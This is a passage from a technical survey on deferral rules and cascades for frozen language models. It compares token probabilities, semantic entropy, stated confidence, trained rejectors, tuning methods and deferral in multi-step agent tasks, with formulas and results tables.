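$$\arg\max_a \Big[u_0(x, a) - \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x, a)\Big]$$

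with weights wᵢ that make the constraints hold. For a limit on deferrals, uᵢ is 1 for "defer" and 0 for every label, so wᵢ acts as the artificial penalty τ did earlier. The same form covers limits on particular types of error, differences in approval rates between groups, and the share of unfamiliar inputs that the model keeps.

If the rule can't break ties at random, finding the best one is NP-hard even under a single deferral limit, so probably no fast general method exists. The problem is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

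The method estimates the scores first and then tunes the weights on n held-out cases. The possible violation of a constraint shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), but errors in the estimated scores add a further term that more tuning cases don't reduce. *Learn then Test* has no such term, so a developer could propose rules with the first method and certify them with *Learn then Test* on separate data.

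The rule above may choose a label other than the frozen model's own answer, which requires access to the class probabilities. If the developer can only decide whether to defer, the constraints may be impossible to meet. For example, if the model and the expert both approve the same 60% of applicants in one group and the same 40% in another, no deferral rule can bring the two approval rates closer, because each applicant gets the same answer from the model and the expert.

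## Deferral rules for frozen language models

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and most of the rejectors described so far use these probabilities. A language model that writes its answer has no list of labels. If the contract company asks its model what notice period a contract requires, the model might write "30 days", "one month" or a paragraph about exceptions.

Exact matching still works for a number, but someone has to judge longer answers. A similarity score or another language model can do this instead, but its mistakes end up in the rejector's training data. The probability of an answer is also a poorer measure of confidence, because the model divides its probability among all the wordings that mean the same thing.

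A confidence threshold also tends to defer long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.006, so a threshold between those values would defer only the long answer.

### Token probabilities

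Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, compared several ways of turning the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of an answer's tokens into one score:

$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i, \qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i, \qquad s_\alpha = \alpha\text{-quantile of } \log p_1, \dots, \log p_n$$

The rule defers answers with low scores. These scores cost almost nothing, because the model computes the probabilities anyway while it writes.

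The tests used FLAN-T5, an early family of Google language models, with a smaller version deferring to a larger one. On French-to-English translations, the sum mostly deferred long outputs, while the average overcorrected for length and mostly deferred short ones. Length was still somewhat useful, since the longest translations often contained repetition and were worth passing to the larger model.

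Both scores can hide a single uncertain token. In a 100-token answer about a notice period, the only token that matters may be the "30", but the 99 confident tokens outweigh it. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes the same problem in longer outputs, where a small fraction of the tokens can account for most of the uncertainty. Setting the quantile α to 0 uses only the least likely token, which in the translation test identified repetitions and unknown characters. However, no single quantile was best on every task.

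Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a rejector, a small five-layer network, on several quantiles, the sum and the average. The table shows the area under the deferral curve, as a percentage change from random deferral.

| Task | Sum | Average | α = 0.8 | Trained rule | Trained rule with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | −2.6 | −0.3 | +7.3 | +10.4 | +12.2 |
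| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −13.1 | +3.6 | +2.4 | +15.5 | +19.6 |
| French to English | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +3.0 | +2.9 |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7 | −5.2 | −9.7 | +5.2 | +5.0 |

The trained rule was the most consistent, though the plain sum beat it on the Swahili questions. The large percentages on TriviaQA correspond to little more than one percentage point of accuracy, because both models were usually wrong. The last column adds internal activations from the small model and from the first decoder layer of the large model. Computing these activations requires both models' weights and means running part of the large model on every case.

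The training target is 1 when only the large model is right and 0 otherwise, so it ignores cases that only the small model gets right. Among the 1,000 held-out contracts, only the human is right on 8.7% of the short ones and 27.5% of the long ones, but the human's net advantage is 2 and 10 points, respectively. A developer who compared this rejector's output with c = 0.05 would defer every contract. The rejector ranks the contracts correctly here, so a threshold tuned on held-out cases would solve the problem. The Diff-01 target would also solve it.

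### Agreement between repeated answers

A developer who sees only text can measure how much the model's answers vary. Semantic entropy does this in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question k times, with random sampling turned on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A small language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p_g is the share of answers in group g:

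$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{g} p_g \log p_g$$

H is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they all differ. If eight of ten answers agree and the other two form a second group, H is about 0.22.

In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested this score on 250 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 answered each problem ten times and could defer to the 12-billion-parameter version. On the small model's answers, the AUROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, was 0.871 for semantic entropy and 0.647 for the average token log-probability.

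The small model's most common answer was right on 37.2% of the problems, and the large model was right on 48.4%. Deferring the 56% of problems with the highest entropy gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for random deferral. The large model's accuracy is low for its size, perhaps because the test limited answers to 256 tokens, so other setups may show different gains.

As noted earlier, a score is less useful for deferral if it also predicts the expert's errors. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, quantifies this by proving that the gain over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates, is

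$$a_h(1 - a_h)\big(A_h - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) - a_e(1 - a_e)\big(A_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where a_h and a_e are the accuracies of model and expert. A_h is the AUROC of the score for the model's answers, and A_e is the AUROC of the same score for the expert's. In the GSM8K test, A_e was 0.639 for semantic entropy and 0.490 for token probability. By this formula, the average gains are 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points, which are much closer together than the two AUROCs for the small model.

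Sampling can also cost more than it saves. If one answer from the small model costs 1 and one from the large model costs γ, a cascade that defers a share d of the cases costs k + dγ. Always using the large model costs γ, so the cascade is cheaper only if

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1 - d}$$

With ten samples and 56% of queries deferred, the cascade saves money only if a call to the large model costs at least 23 times as much as a call to the small one (γ ≥ 23). Pishehvar and colleagues roughly estimate γ at 12 from the difference in model size. At that ratio, the cascade costs as much as 16.7 small-model calls per query, compared with 12 for the large model alone. Five samples gave nearly the same AUROC as ten and reduced the cost to between 9.8 and 11.6, with accuracy at least equal to the large model's. Three samples lowered the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.791. The cascade is more likely to save money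 when the expert is a human reviewer, whose time usually costs far more than ten short model answers.

Agreement among sampled answers sometimes measures only how hard a question looks. On synthetic arithmetic problems, semantic entropy reached AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, but counting the digits and operations in each problem gave 0.839 and 0.830. A developer should try a simple count like this before sampling. On GSM8K, though, the number of steps in the reference solution reached only 0.649, even though a deployed system wouldn't have the reference solution.

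The score also fails when a model repeats the same mistake every time, because the entropy is then zero. The entropy can also be too high when the answer is correct. When Pishehvar and colleagues compared whole responses, a model asked for the capital of Australia kept naming Canberra but added different invented details each time, and the entropy came out near its maximum. They solved this by extracting the final answer before grouping.

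A deferral rule can use agreement between different models instead of repeated sampling from one. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) queried several small models once each, kept the answer most similar to the others, and deferred to Llama 3.1-70B when similarity was low. Using 40% of the large model's compute, this method scored 84.3% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, compared with 82.3% for the best cascade based on token probabilities and 82.7% for the large model alone. On TriviaQA, token probabilities did better, scoring 77.6% against 75.0%. Some of the gain on SQuAD may come from choosing among several answers, which would help even without deferral.

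### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares three ways to ask. The model can state one number along with its answer, give two candidate answers with a probability for each, or divide 100% among several candidates, including "none of the above". A single number lets the model consider only its preferred answer, whereas dividing 100% forces it to leave some probability for the others. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) instead uses a second call that shows the model its full response and asks for a score from 0 to 100.

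Another variant, often called P(True), asks the model whether the answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. Because this is the probability of a single token, the length of the answer doesn't bias it directly. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a similar score with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on multiple-choice science questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.32, compared with 0.38 for the averaged token score and 0.58 for the summed one. A gap of 0.32 is still far too large for a developer to treat the score as the probability that the answer is correct.

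Stated confidence takes only a few extra tokens or one extra call, but it can be nearly useless on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 competition mathematics problems, and the model got almost all of them wrong. Only three problems yielded a readable confidence score, and those scores averaged 92%. On 50 graduate-level science questions, stated confidence was better than agreement by one measure and worse by another, and the sample was too small to show which is better overall.

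The problem persists in newer models. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,953 test responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.610. Rescaling the confidence scores with a fitted curve reduced their calibration error from 0.299 to 0.034 but left the AUROC unchanged, because the curve doesn't change the order of the scores.

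### A separate model that reads the text

To do better, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned a separate open model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions and responses marked right or wrong. It outputs one of two tokens, which in effect mean "correct" and "incorrect", and the probability of the "correct" token is the confidence score. The AUROC on the same test responses was 0.863, and a version a tenth of the size did almost as well. Each score takes one pass through the fine-tuned model and no further call to the frozen one.

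This result partly reflects the mix of test questions. The input can include the names of the benchmark and the answering model, and the AUROC fell to 0.813 without them. Since the test combined 20 benchmarks, a score can reach a high AUROC by being lower on questions from the hard benchmarks, which would help less at a company whose questions all come from one source. However, Hayes and colleagues found that the score ranked right answers above wrong ones on 397 questions where the seven models disagreed, so it also depends on the response itself.

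The trained model transferred to 13 models not used in its training, with an average AUROC of 0.814. A developer could therefore keep using it after the provider replaces the frozen model, but would need to rescale its scores. On four open models, rescaling with about 100 labelled answers reduced the calibration error from 0.21–0.30 to 0.05–0.08.

Such a model estimates only whether the frozen model is right. A rejector can instead read the prompt alone and choose between the model and its experts before any of them runs. In *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024) built such a rejector for questions whose answer is a passage in a given text. The frozen predictor was Llama-3.2-1B, and the experts were ALBERT-Base and the much larger ALBERT-XXL, both specialised in this task. The rejector was a TinyBERT model with 4.39 million parameters,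 0.35% of the predictor's size.

An answer here consists of a start and an end position, so the rejector gives each model one score for the start and one for the end. It adds the two and sends the question to the model with the highest total. Let C_j be the penalty for choosing option j, which for an expert includes a consultation cost, and q_j the rejector's softmax output. The training loss for each position is

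$$-\sum_{j} \Big(\sum_{i \neq j} C_i\Big) \log q_j$$

With a single expert, this is the loss Narasimhan and colleagues proposed for training the decision directly. The two-stage theory described earlier therefore also applies here, including a separate error term for the frozen model.

On SQuAD and TriviaQA, the system was about as accurate as Llama-3-8B while using at most a quarter of the computation per unit of accuracy. This result reflects the specialised experts as much as the rejector, because an untuned 1-billion-parameter model is weak at this task. In a second test, ALBERT-Base deferred to ALBERT-XXL. With a penalty of 0.25 for each consultation, the ratio of accuracy to total penalty was 12.16, compared with about 3.36 for three earlier routers. A rule that always defers would score almost exactly the same as those routers, so they probably did not account for the penalty. The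 ratio is also a poor measure, since a system can raise it by rarely consulting the expert.

### How much accuracy text-only access costs

Many developers can't choose which signals to use. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most commercial APIs provide neither token probabilities nor internal activations. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support token probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user could get token probabilities only with reasoning switched off, and not together with structured output.

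The survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) states that access to a model's internals allows more precise uncertainty estimates. For deferral, though, Bouchard's experiments suggest that the loss from text-only access is usually small. The experiments cover five benchmarks and eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7. For each budget, Bouchard chose the best cascade of up to two models and compared it with the best single model at that price.

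Seven of the deferral rules use token probabilities. The other two use only an embedding of the prompt and the answer, which is a list of numbers that summarises the text. One of these predicts whether the current model is right, and the other uses Diff-01, the difference target described earlier. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy over the best single model.

| Benchmark | Best of seven token rules | Text rule, model's errors | Text rule, difference |
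|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.09 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

When trained on the difference, the text rule was ahead on three benchmarks by 0.2 to 0.6 points, but behind by 0.6 on SimpleQA and 1.6 on MMLU. Token probabilities may work better on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer can be a single letter, which avoids the problems of length and wording.

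The text rule trained only on the current model's errors never beat any of the token rules. An embedding probably captures a question's topic and style better than whether a particular answer is right. It can still show which kinds of question the next model handles better.

Deferral rules for text-only access need a sample of questions with marked answers from both models. Bouchard used half of each benchmark for this sample and for choosing thresholds. A rule based on a plain token score needs labels only to set the threshold. The text rule also overfits more easily. On SimpleQA, allowing cascades of up to five models instead of two lowered its test accuracy by 4.5 points. Longer cascades rarely helped with any rule, and the largest average gain was 0.43 points.

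Agreement needs no training labels but requires more model calls. It beat token probabilities on GSM8K and SQuAD, as described above. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found the same for question answering in general, especially when questions are ambiguous.

A developer can also run an open model on the same question and use its uncertainty as a substitute for the frozen model's. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) used LLaVA-1.5-13B to estimate GPT-4o's uncertainty about images, and this worked better than GPT-4o's stated confidence. But when Hayes and colleagues used five samples from Qwen3-VL-8B as a substitute for much stronger models, the AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than chance. A substitute can only help if both models do poorly on the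 same questions, which is less likely when one is much stronger.

### Learning from deferred cases only

The trained rules above need labelled cases before deployment. A company could instead start without any and learn from its reviewers' answers, but it would see the correct answer only for the cases it defers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a frozen language model and reviewers who can fall behind.

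The model reports one of K confidence levels for each case, such as the number of samples that agree, and is right with an unknown probability h_j at level j. Deferred cases wait in a queue, and the correct answer arrives only after the review. If the h_j were known, the best rule would be to defer when

$$c_e\,(1 - h_j) > M_t(b)$$

c_e is the cost of a wrong answer. M_t(b) is the cost of a review at time t plus the expected waiting costs that one more case adds when b cases are already queued. This is the earlier comparison, now assuming that the reviewer never errs and that the cost of deferring rises with the queue.

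In the experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round a case waited. The reviewers finished a case in 35% of the rounds. Even when the queue is empty, deferring a case adds a waiting penalty of about 0.06, so deferral is never worthwhile for cases on which the model is right more than 69% of the time. This limit falls as the queue grows.

A system that simply uses the observed accuracy at each level can get stuck. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some level, but happens to be right on the first three reviewed cases. The estimate is then 100%, the system stops deferring, and no new label arrives to correct it. Saketos and colleagues avoid this with a deliberately pessimistic estimate. If n reviewed cases at a level have an observed accuracy ĥ_j, they use the lowest value q that satisfies

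$$n \cdot \mathrm{kl}(\hat h_j, q) \le \log T + \log\log T$$

where T is the total number of rounds and kl is the relative entropy, a measure of how surprising the observed accuracy would be if the true one were q. With T = 100,000, three correct answers out of three give an estimate of only 1%. A perfect record reaches 69% after 39 reviews, and by then the system stops deferring that level.

They measure regret, the extra cost compared with a system that knows every h_j from the start. Regret grows only with the logarithm of T if no level's accuracy is too close to the point where deferring becomes worthwhile. In the worst case it grows roughly with √(KT), and they prove that no method can do substantially better.

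The experiments used two small Qwen3 models, with 20 samples per question. On two mathematics datasets, agreement between the samples was informative about accuracy, and a rule that treated the share of agreeing samples as the true accuracy was competitive with the basic version of the algorithm. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy hardly varied with agreement unless all the samples agreed, and the same rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of the algorithm's best version. The analysis assumes that reviewers are always right and that the model's accuracy at each level of agreement stays constant, so an unannounced update by the provider could leave the system relying on old estimates.

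*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a related situation in which reviewers come and go, and the system learns only about the option it chose. Feedback is more generous in Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, who predict numbers and see the true outcome every round, as a weather forecaster does. Their system also corrects the expert's answer before using it. If h is the model's prediction and m the expert's, the final prediction is

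$$\hat y = m + \Delta(m - h)$$

where the system learns the correction Δ from earlier consultations. An expert whose forecasts are always two degrees too high then becomes worth consulting. On four series of data, the method had a lower total cost than seven others that used expert answers unchanged. It has to avoid a similar trap to the one in the review queue, because poor early corrections make an expert look too expensive, and the system can't improve them if it stops asking.

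## What tuning the acting language model adds

The sample of 1,000 contracts includes 162 that only the human gets right. A perfect rejector would defer exactly these, reaching an accuracy of 0.902 and a score of 0.894 after subtracting the cost of the consultations. The retrained network from the earlier example scores 0.902, above the 0.894 limit, although its rule uses only a contract's length.

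Tuning a language model can make its confidence more informative, which a separate rejector might also achieve. Tuning can also change the model's answers so that it is right more often on the cases it keeps, whereas a rejector cannot change the answers.

### Prompts

The smallest change is to add an instruction. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, tried two instructions on Gemma 2B, a small Google model that could defer to Gemma 7B. One was to respond with low confidence if uncertain, and the other was to answer "N" if uncertain. Neither reliably improved on the model without the instruction, and the model often failed to answer "N" when it was wrong.

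A developer who asks a model to decide when to escalate also depends on the model's implicit threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that these thresholds differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5 and by 38 points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. Neither size nor architecture predicted them, so a developer has to measure each model's threshold before using the model.

### Small added modules

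Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, keep the model's weights frozen and train two "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers that the model processes as if they were extra words. Their method, ASPIRE, has three steps:

1. Train the first soft prompt to improve the model's answers on the task.
2. Generate several answers to each training question and mark them right or wrong.
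3. Train the second soft prompt, placed after the answer, so that the model's next word is "correct" or "wrong" as appropriate.

The final confidence score combines the average token log-probability s_avg with the result of the third step:

$$(1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{avg}} + \alpha \log P(\text{``correct''} \mid \text{question, answer})$$

ASPIRE raised the AUROC on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, from 74.61% to 80.25% compared with earlier methods. The area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered rose less, from 91.23% to 92.63%. The experiments used the old model families OPT and GPT-2, and the system abstained instead of consulting an expert.

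The second soft prompt comes after the answer, so it can't change the answer. It is in effect a post-hoc rejector that runs on the predictor's own weights.

*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2024) introduces Self-REF, a tuning method that can also change the model's answers. The untuned model first answers the training questions. The developer then adds a "confident" token to each right answer and an "unconfident" token to each wrong one, and tunes the model on these labeled answers with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weights. The training loss excludes the text of the wrong answers so that tuning doesn't make them more likely. The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens.

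In the main test, Llama3-8B could defer to an untuned Llama3-70B. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama3-8B had to defer for the pair to match Llama3-70B's accuracy.

| Confidence score | MMLU | OpenbookQA (science) | GSM8K | MedQA (medical exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, stated confidence | 100 | 75 | 92 | 100 |
| Untuned model, token probabilities | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
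| Tuned model, token probabilities | 90 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Tuned model, confidence tokens | 39 | 49 | 65 | 40 |

Ordinary fine-tuning saves 10 to 20 points compared with using the untuned model's token probabilities, and the confidence tokens save another 5 to 51. Chuang and colleagues suggest that their tuning also gave the small model new knowledge, but this is probably not the main reason for the second saving, because the training data contain no corrected answers, only the model's own answers with a mark. The comparison didn't include a separate model that reads the question and the answer, like the one Hayes and colleagues trained. Such a model learns from the same kind of marks and might achieve much of the same saving.

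The tokens are also less useful on unfamiliar questions. When Chuang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on OpenbookQA and tested it on MMLU, 70% of the questions had to go to the larger model instead of 39%. This halves the saving, although they describe the loss from such transfer as slight.

### Tuning confidence directly

Rabanser and colleagues tune the small model's own weights with a loss called Gatekeeper. If q_k is the probability the model gives to option k out of K, and y is the correct option, the loss on one case is

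$$\begin{cases} -\alpha \log q_y & \text{if the model is right} \\[4pt] (1-\alpha)\sum_{k} q_k \log (K q_k) & \text{if the model is wrong} \end{cases}$$

For a language model, each token is one case. The first line of the loss raises the model's confidence in right answers. The second is lowest when all the options have equal probability, so training moves the model away from its wrong answers without moving it towards the correct ones. After tuning, the model defers when its confidence falls below an ordinary threshold.

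The frozen baseline was Gemma 2B after ordinary fine-tuning on the task. Rabanser and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement over random deferral that each model achieved. They report that Gatekeeper multiplied this share by 7 on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, and by 10 on the hard part. An ideal rule would have a share of 1, so the baseline's share on the hard part was at most about 0.1.

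The tuning that improved deferral also reduced the model's own accuracy. Low values of α produced the best deferral and the largest fall in accuracy, while high values roughly preserved accuracy but improved deferral much less. Rabanser and colleagues describe the model as unlearning difficult cases.

Their measure can hide this loss because a weaker model leaves more room for improvement. Suppose the expert is right on 90% of cases, and a fixed model that is right on 80% achieves half of the possible improvement at every deferral rate. Suppose also that a tuned version is right on 60% but achieves four fifths of the possible improvement. At a deferral rate of 20%, combined accuracy with the expert is 86% for the fixed model and 73% for the tuned one. Developers should therefore compare combined accuracy at the same deferral rate.

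The loss also doesn't depend on which cases the expert gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the larger model never fails where the smaller one succeeds. Gatekeeper therefore doesn't teach the model to complement a particular expert. A separate rejector could be trained for the same improvement in confidence without lowering the model's accuracy. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) treats the reliability of the tuned confidence on corrupted inputs as an open question.

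The cascade-aware training of Wang and colleagues does use the expert's errors. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[\text{the small or the large model predicts token } i \text{ correctly}]\;\log p_i$$

where p_i is the small model's probability for the correct token. Training skips the tokens that both models get wrong. It still includes those that only the large model gets right, so the small model doesn't give up on everything the expert could handle.

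The tests paired two sizes of Google's PaLM-2. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, cascade-aware training raised the pair's accuracy by 2 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning when about 20% of the questions went to the large model. It didn't clearly lower the small model's own accuracy, and it improved the small model's translations.

Wang and colleagues also split the pair's accuracy into the parts from kept and deferred questions, and found that the whole gain came from the kept ones. On one reading task, MultiRC, the newly trained model was better even without deferral, so its answers had improved. They suggest that skipping hopeless tokens works partly by removing noisy labels, which would help a model with no expert to defer to. On another task, ReCoRD, the two small models were equally accurate alone and differed only once some questions were deferred.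 This could reflect better confidence, or errors that had moved to the deferred questions. A separate rejector could match only the improvement in confidence.

### Training a model to ask for help

Fang and colleagues compared their joint training by reinforcement learning with models tuned only to solve mathematics problems. The table gives results on the test set that matches the training data, with at most 30% of problems deferred to DeepSeek-R1.

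| System | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model alone | 56.1% | 51.2% |
| Tuned model, random deferral | 67.2% | 65.1% |
| Tuned model, separate router | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| Joint training | 80.4% | 79.5% |
| Tuned model, perfect rejector | 86.1% | 81.2% |

The last row is a calculated upper limit. DeepSeek-R1 solves 98.4% of the problems, so a perfect rejector could gain 30 points by filling its whole quota with problems that only DeepSeek-R1 solves.

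Both jointly trained systems stay below this limit, so better deferral could in principle explain their whole lead. The jointly trained Llama model solved about 50.5% of all the problems itself while deferring 30%, and the tuned model solved 51.2% when it answered every problem. To match that, a rejector for the tuned model would have to defer 30% while keeping nearly every problem the model can solve. Joint training more likely also helped Llama solve problems that the tuned model could not. For Qwen, a rejector would have to keep about nine tenths of the solvable problems, which is less demanding. The two designs also used different training algorithms, so any improvement in the answers could come from the algorithm rather than from the model adapting to its expert.

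A stronger separate router, which is as large as the acting model and reasons about the problem before routing it, reached 73.6% with Qwen and 72.7% with Llama. Fang and colleagues also tested AutoMix, in which the small model checks its own answer before deciding whether to defer. AutoMix scored 59.4% with Qwen and 55.3% with Llama, worse than random deferral, so its results are weak evidence of how a well-trained checker could perform.

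The jointly trained model can stop in the middle of a solution to call for help, which saves computation that a rejector reading finished answers can't. The Qwen model wrote 185 words on average before calling, and it called within the first 30 words in only 0.37% of cases. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the Llama model called after an average of 205 tokens, while its own solutions took 430.

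It is harder to tell whether joint training weakens the model when it works alone. As Fang and colleagues raised the limit on calls from 20% to 50%, the share of all problems that the Qwen model solved by itself fell from 55.1% to 41.3%. But a model that hands off more problems will solve fewer by itself even if its ability hasn't changed. Measuring lost ability would require a test with deferral switched off.

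A later method adjusts the penalty for calling during training. *Joint Continual Learning of Local Language Models and Cloud Offloading Decisions* (2026) gives response i a reward R_i for a correct result and a cost c_i of 1 if it calls the large model. The training signal is

$$(R_i - \bar R) - \lambda\,(c_i - \bar c), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - b)\big)$$

where bars mark averages over responses to the same problem, d is the current deferral rate, b is the target, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty λ rises when the model calls too often and falls when it calls too rarely. It plays the role that τ played in the best rule for a fixed budget.

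With a target of deferring 30% of the mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1 together solved 84.5%, against 78.1% with the algorithm by Fang and colleagues and 73.1% with a separate router. The paper attributes the gain to better allocation of problems, not a stronger small model. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because the same model solved 55.3% of the problems when tuned to work alone, so a perfect rejector that deferred 30% would reach at most 85.3%. Unless the system deferred more than 30% in the test, allocation alone could explain the result only if it came within a point of that limit.

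Reinforcement learning doesn't require changing the acting model. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) describes using it to train a small policy network that chooses between frozen language models, with rewards that cover a whole conversation.

### The case for a separate rule

For a developer who could tune the model, the first argument for a separate rule is that it is easy to replace. Soen and colleagues want a rule to adapt to new deferral rates without full retraining, and many separate rejectors need only a new threshold. The same is true of ASPIRE, Self-REF and Gatekeeper, which also produce a continuous score. Systems trained by reinforcement learning are less flexible because training builds the penalty for calling into the weights. *Joint Continual Learning of Local Language Models and Cloud Offloading Decisions* leaves changing the budget without retraining to future work.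 Fang and colleagues also had to tune the reward for calling separately for each model. With a reward of 1 for solving a problem alone, the best reward for a successful call was roughly 0.25 to 0.45 for Qwen and 0.55 to 0.70 for Llama.

The evidence is more mixed when the expert changes. After training the Qwen model with DeepSeek-R1 as the expert, Fang and colleagues switched to a weaker expert, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell only from 66.7% to 66.1%. Retraining may be unnecessary if the new expert is also much stronger than the small model on everything. Switching to a specialist or a human would be a harder test. Replacing a separate rule also takes some work, since *L2D-Clinical* needs labelled cases to train its rule. *L2D-Clinical* also tested only one family of language models as the expert.

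A developer can also audit a separate rule on its own. Running a new rejector on stored cases and answers shows which decisions it changes, whereas a newly tuned model may change its answers at the same time. The large differences in *Act or Escalate?* show why built-in deferral needs testing, but that study also measured the deferral from outside the model. The argument that separation makes audits more reliable rests on engineering reasoning rather than an experiment comparing the two designs.

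There is better evidence that tuning can disturb behaviour the developer has already tested. Gatekeeper lowered accuracy, and further training on new tasks can do more damage. In *Joint Continual Learning of Local Language Models and Cloud Offloading Decisions*, a Llama-3.2-3B model tuned on mathematics and science solved 51.6% of the mathematics problems, but only 33.2% after further tuning on programming and general knowledge. This run involved no deferral, so the fall shows a risk of tuning in general. A 7B Qwen model kept most of its ability in a similar test. The paper also argues that small models on users' devices must keep adapting to new tasks, in which case the developer has no fixed behaviour to preserve.

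Some developers can get part of the benefit of tuning without this risk. If they have the weights, they can train an adapter that is active only after the model has finished its answer, like ASPIRE's second soft prompt. They can also tune a different model. *ComplLLM* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-8B to find information that complements what a decision-maker already uses, and leaves the decision-maker unchanged.

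## Deferral inside multi-step agent tasks

Suppose the contract company gives its model access to email and a supplier database, and asks it to renew an agreement. Working as an agent, the model looks up the notice period, compares prices, drafts a letter and sends it, using the result of each step in the next. Before every action, a deferral rule has to determine whether the agent should proceed or defer.

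These decisions depend on one another. If the agent misreads the notice period at the second step, every later step uses the wrong date, and the mistake may surface only when the supplier rejects the letter, when it is too late to take it back. The agent's confidence may also stay high throughout, because the later steps make sense given the wrong date.

The best rule changes accordingly. Let V(s) be the probability that the run succeeds from situation s, given the model, expert and rule that will handle the remaining steps. If c is measured in failed runs, deferring a step is worthwhile when

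$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid \text{expert acts}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid \text{model acts}\big] > c$$

where s' is the situation after the step. For a single question, V is 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one, which gives the earlier comparison of p_e(x) − p_h(x) with c. In a longer run, a mistake that the agent can reverse hardly lowers V, while deleting the only copy of a file may lower it to zero.

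This gap is hard to estimate because often nobody can mark a single step as right or wrong. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) therefore uses disagreement between a weak and a strong model about the next action. Disagreement is easy to check but doesn't show which model is right.

### Why stored runs are a poor guide

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested whether developers with stored runs from both models can simulate deferral by inserting the large model's recorded results into the small model's run. The experiments used programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3 models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. Each run forked at 30% and 70% of its length. At each point, one fork switched to the other model and a control fork continued with the same one.

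After an early switch to the larger model, the next action differed from the stored run in 74% of forks, compared with 35% of controls. After an early switch to the smaller model, it differed in 77% of forks and 6% of controls. On average, forks with an early switch matched only the first 3% to 8% of the remaining stored actions before diverging.

Forecasts based on stored runs missed all three successes that switching produced and predicted two that never happened. This is weak evidence about outcomes, because there are only five cases and neither model alone solved more than 3% of the tasks. The evidence that switching changes later steps is much stronger, so a developer has to test a rule by running it live.

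### How missed deferrals add up

If a rule misses each harmful step with probability m, and a run offers n independent chances to miss one, the probability of at least one miss is

$$1 - (1 - m)^n$$

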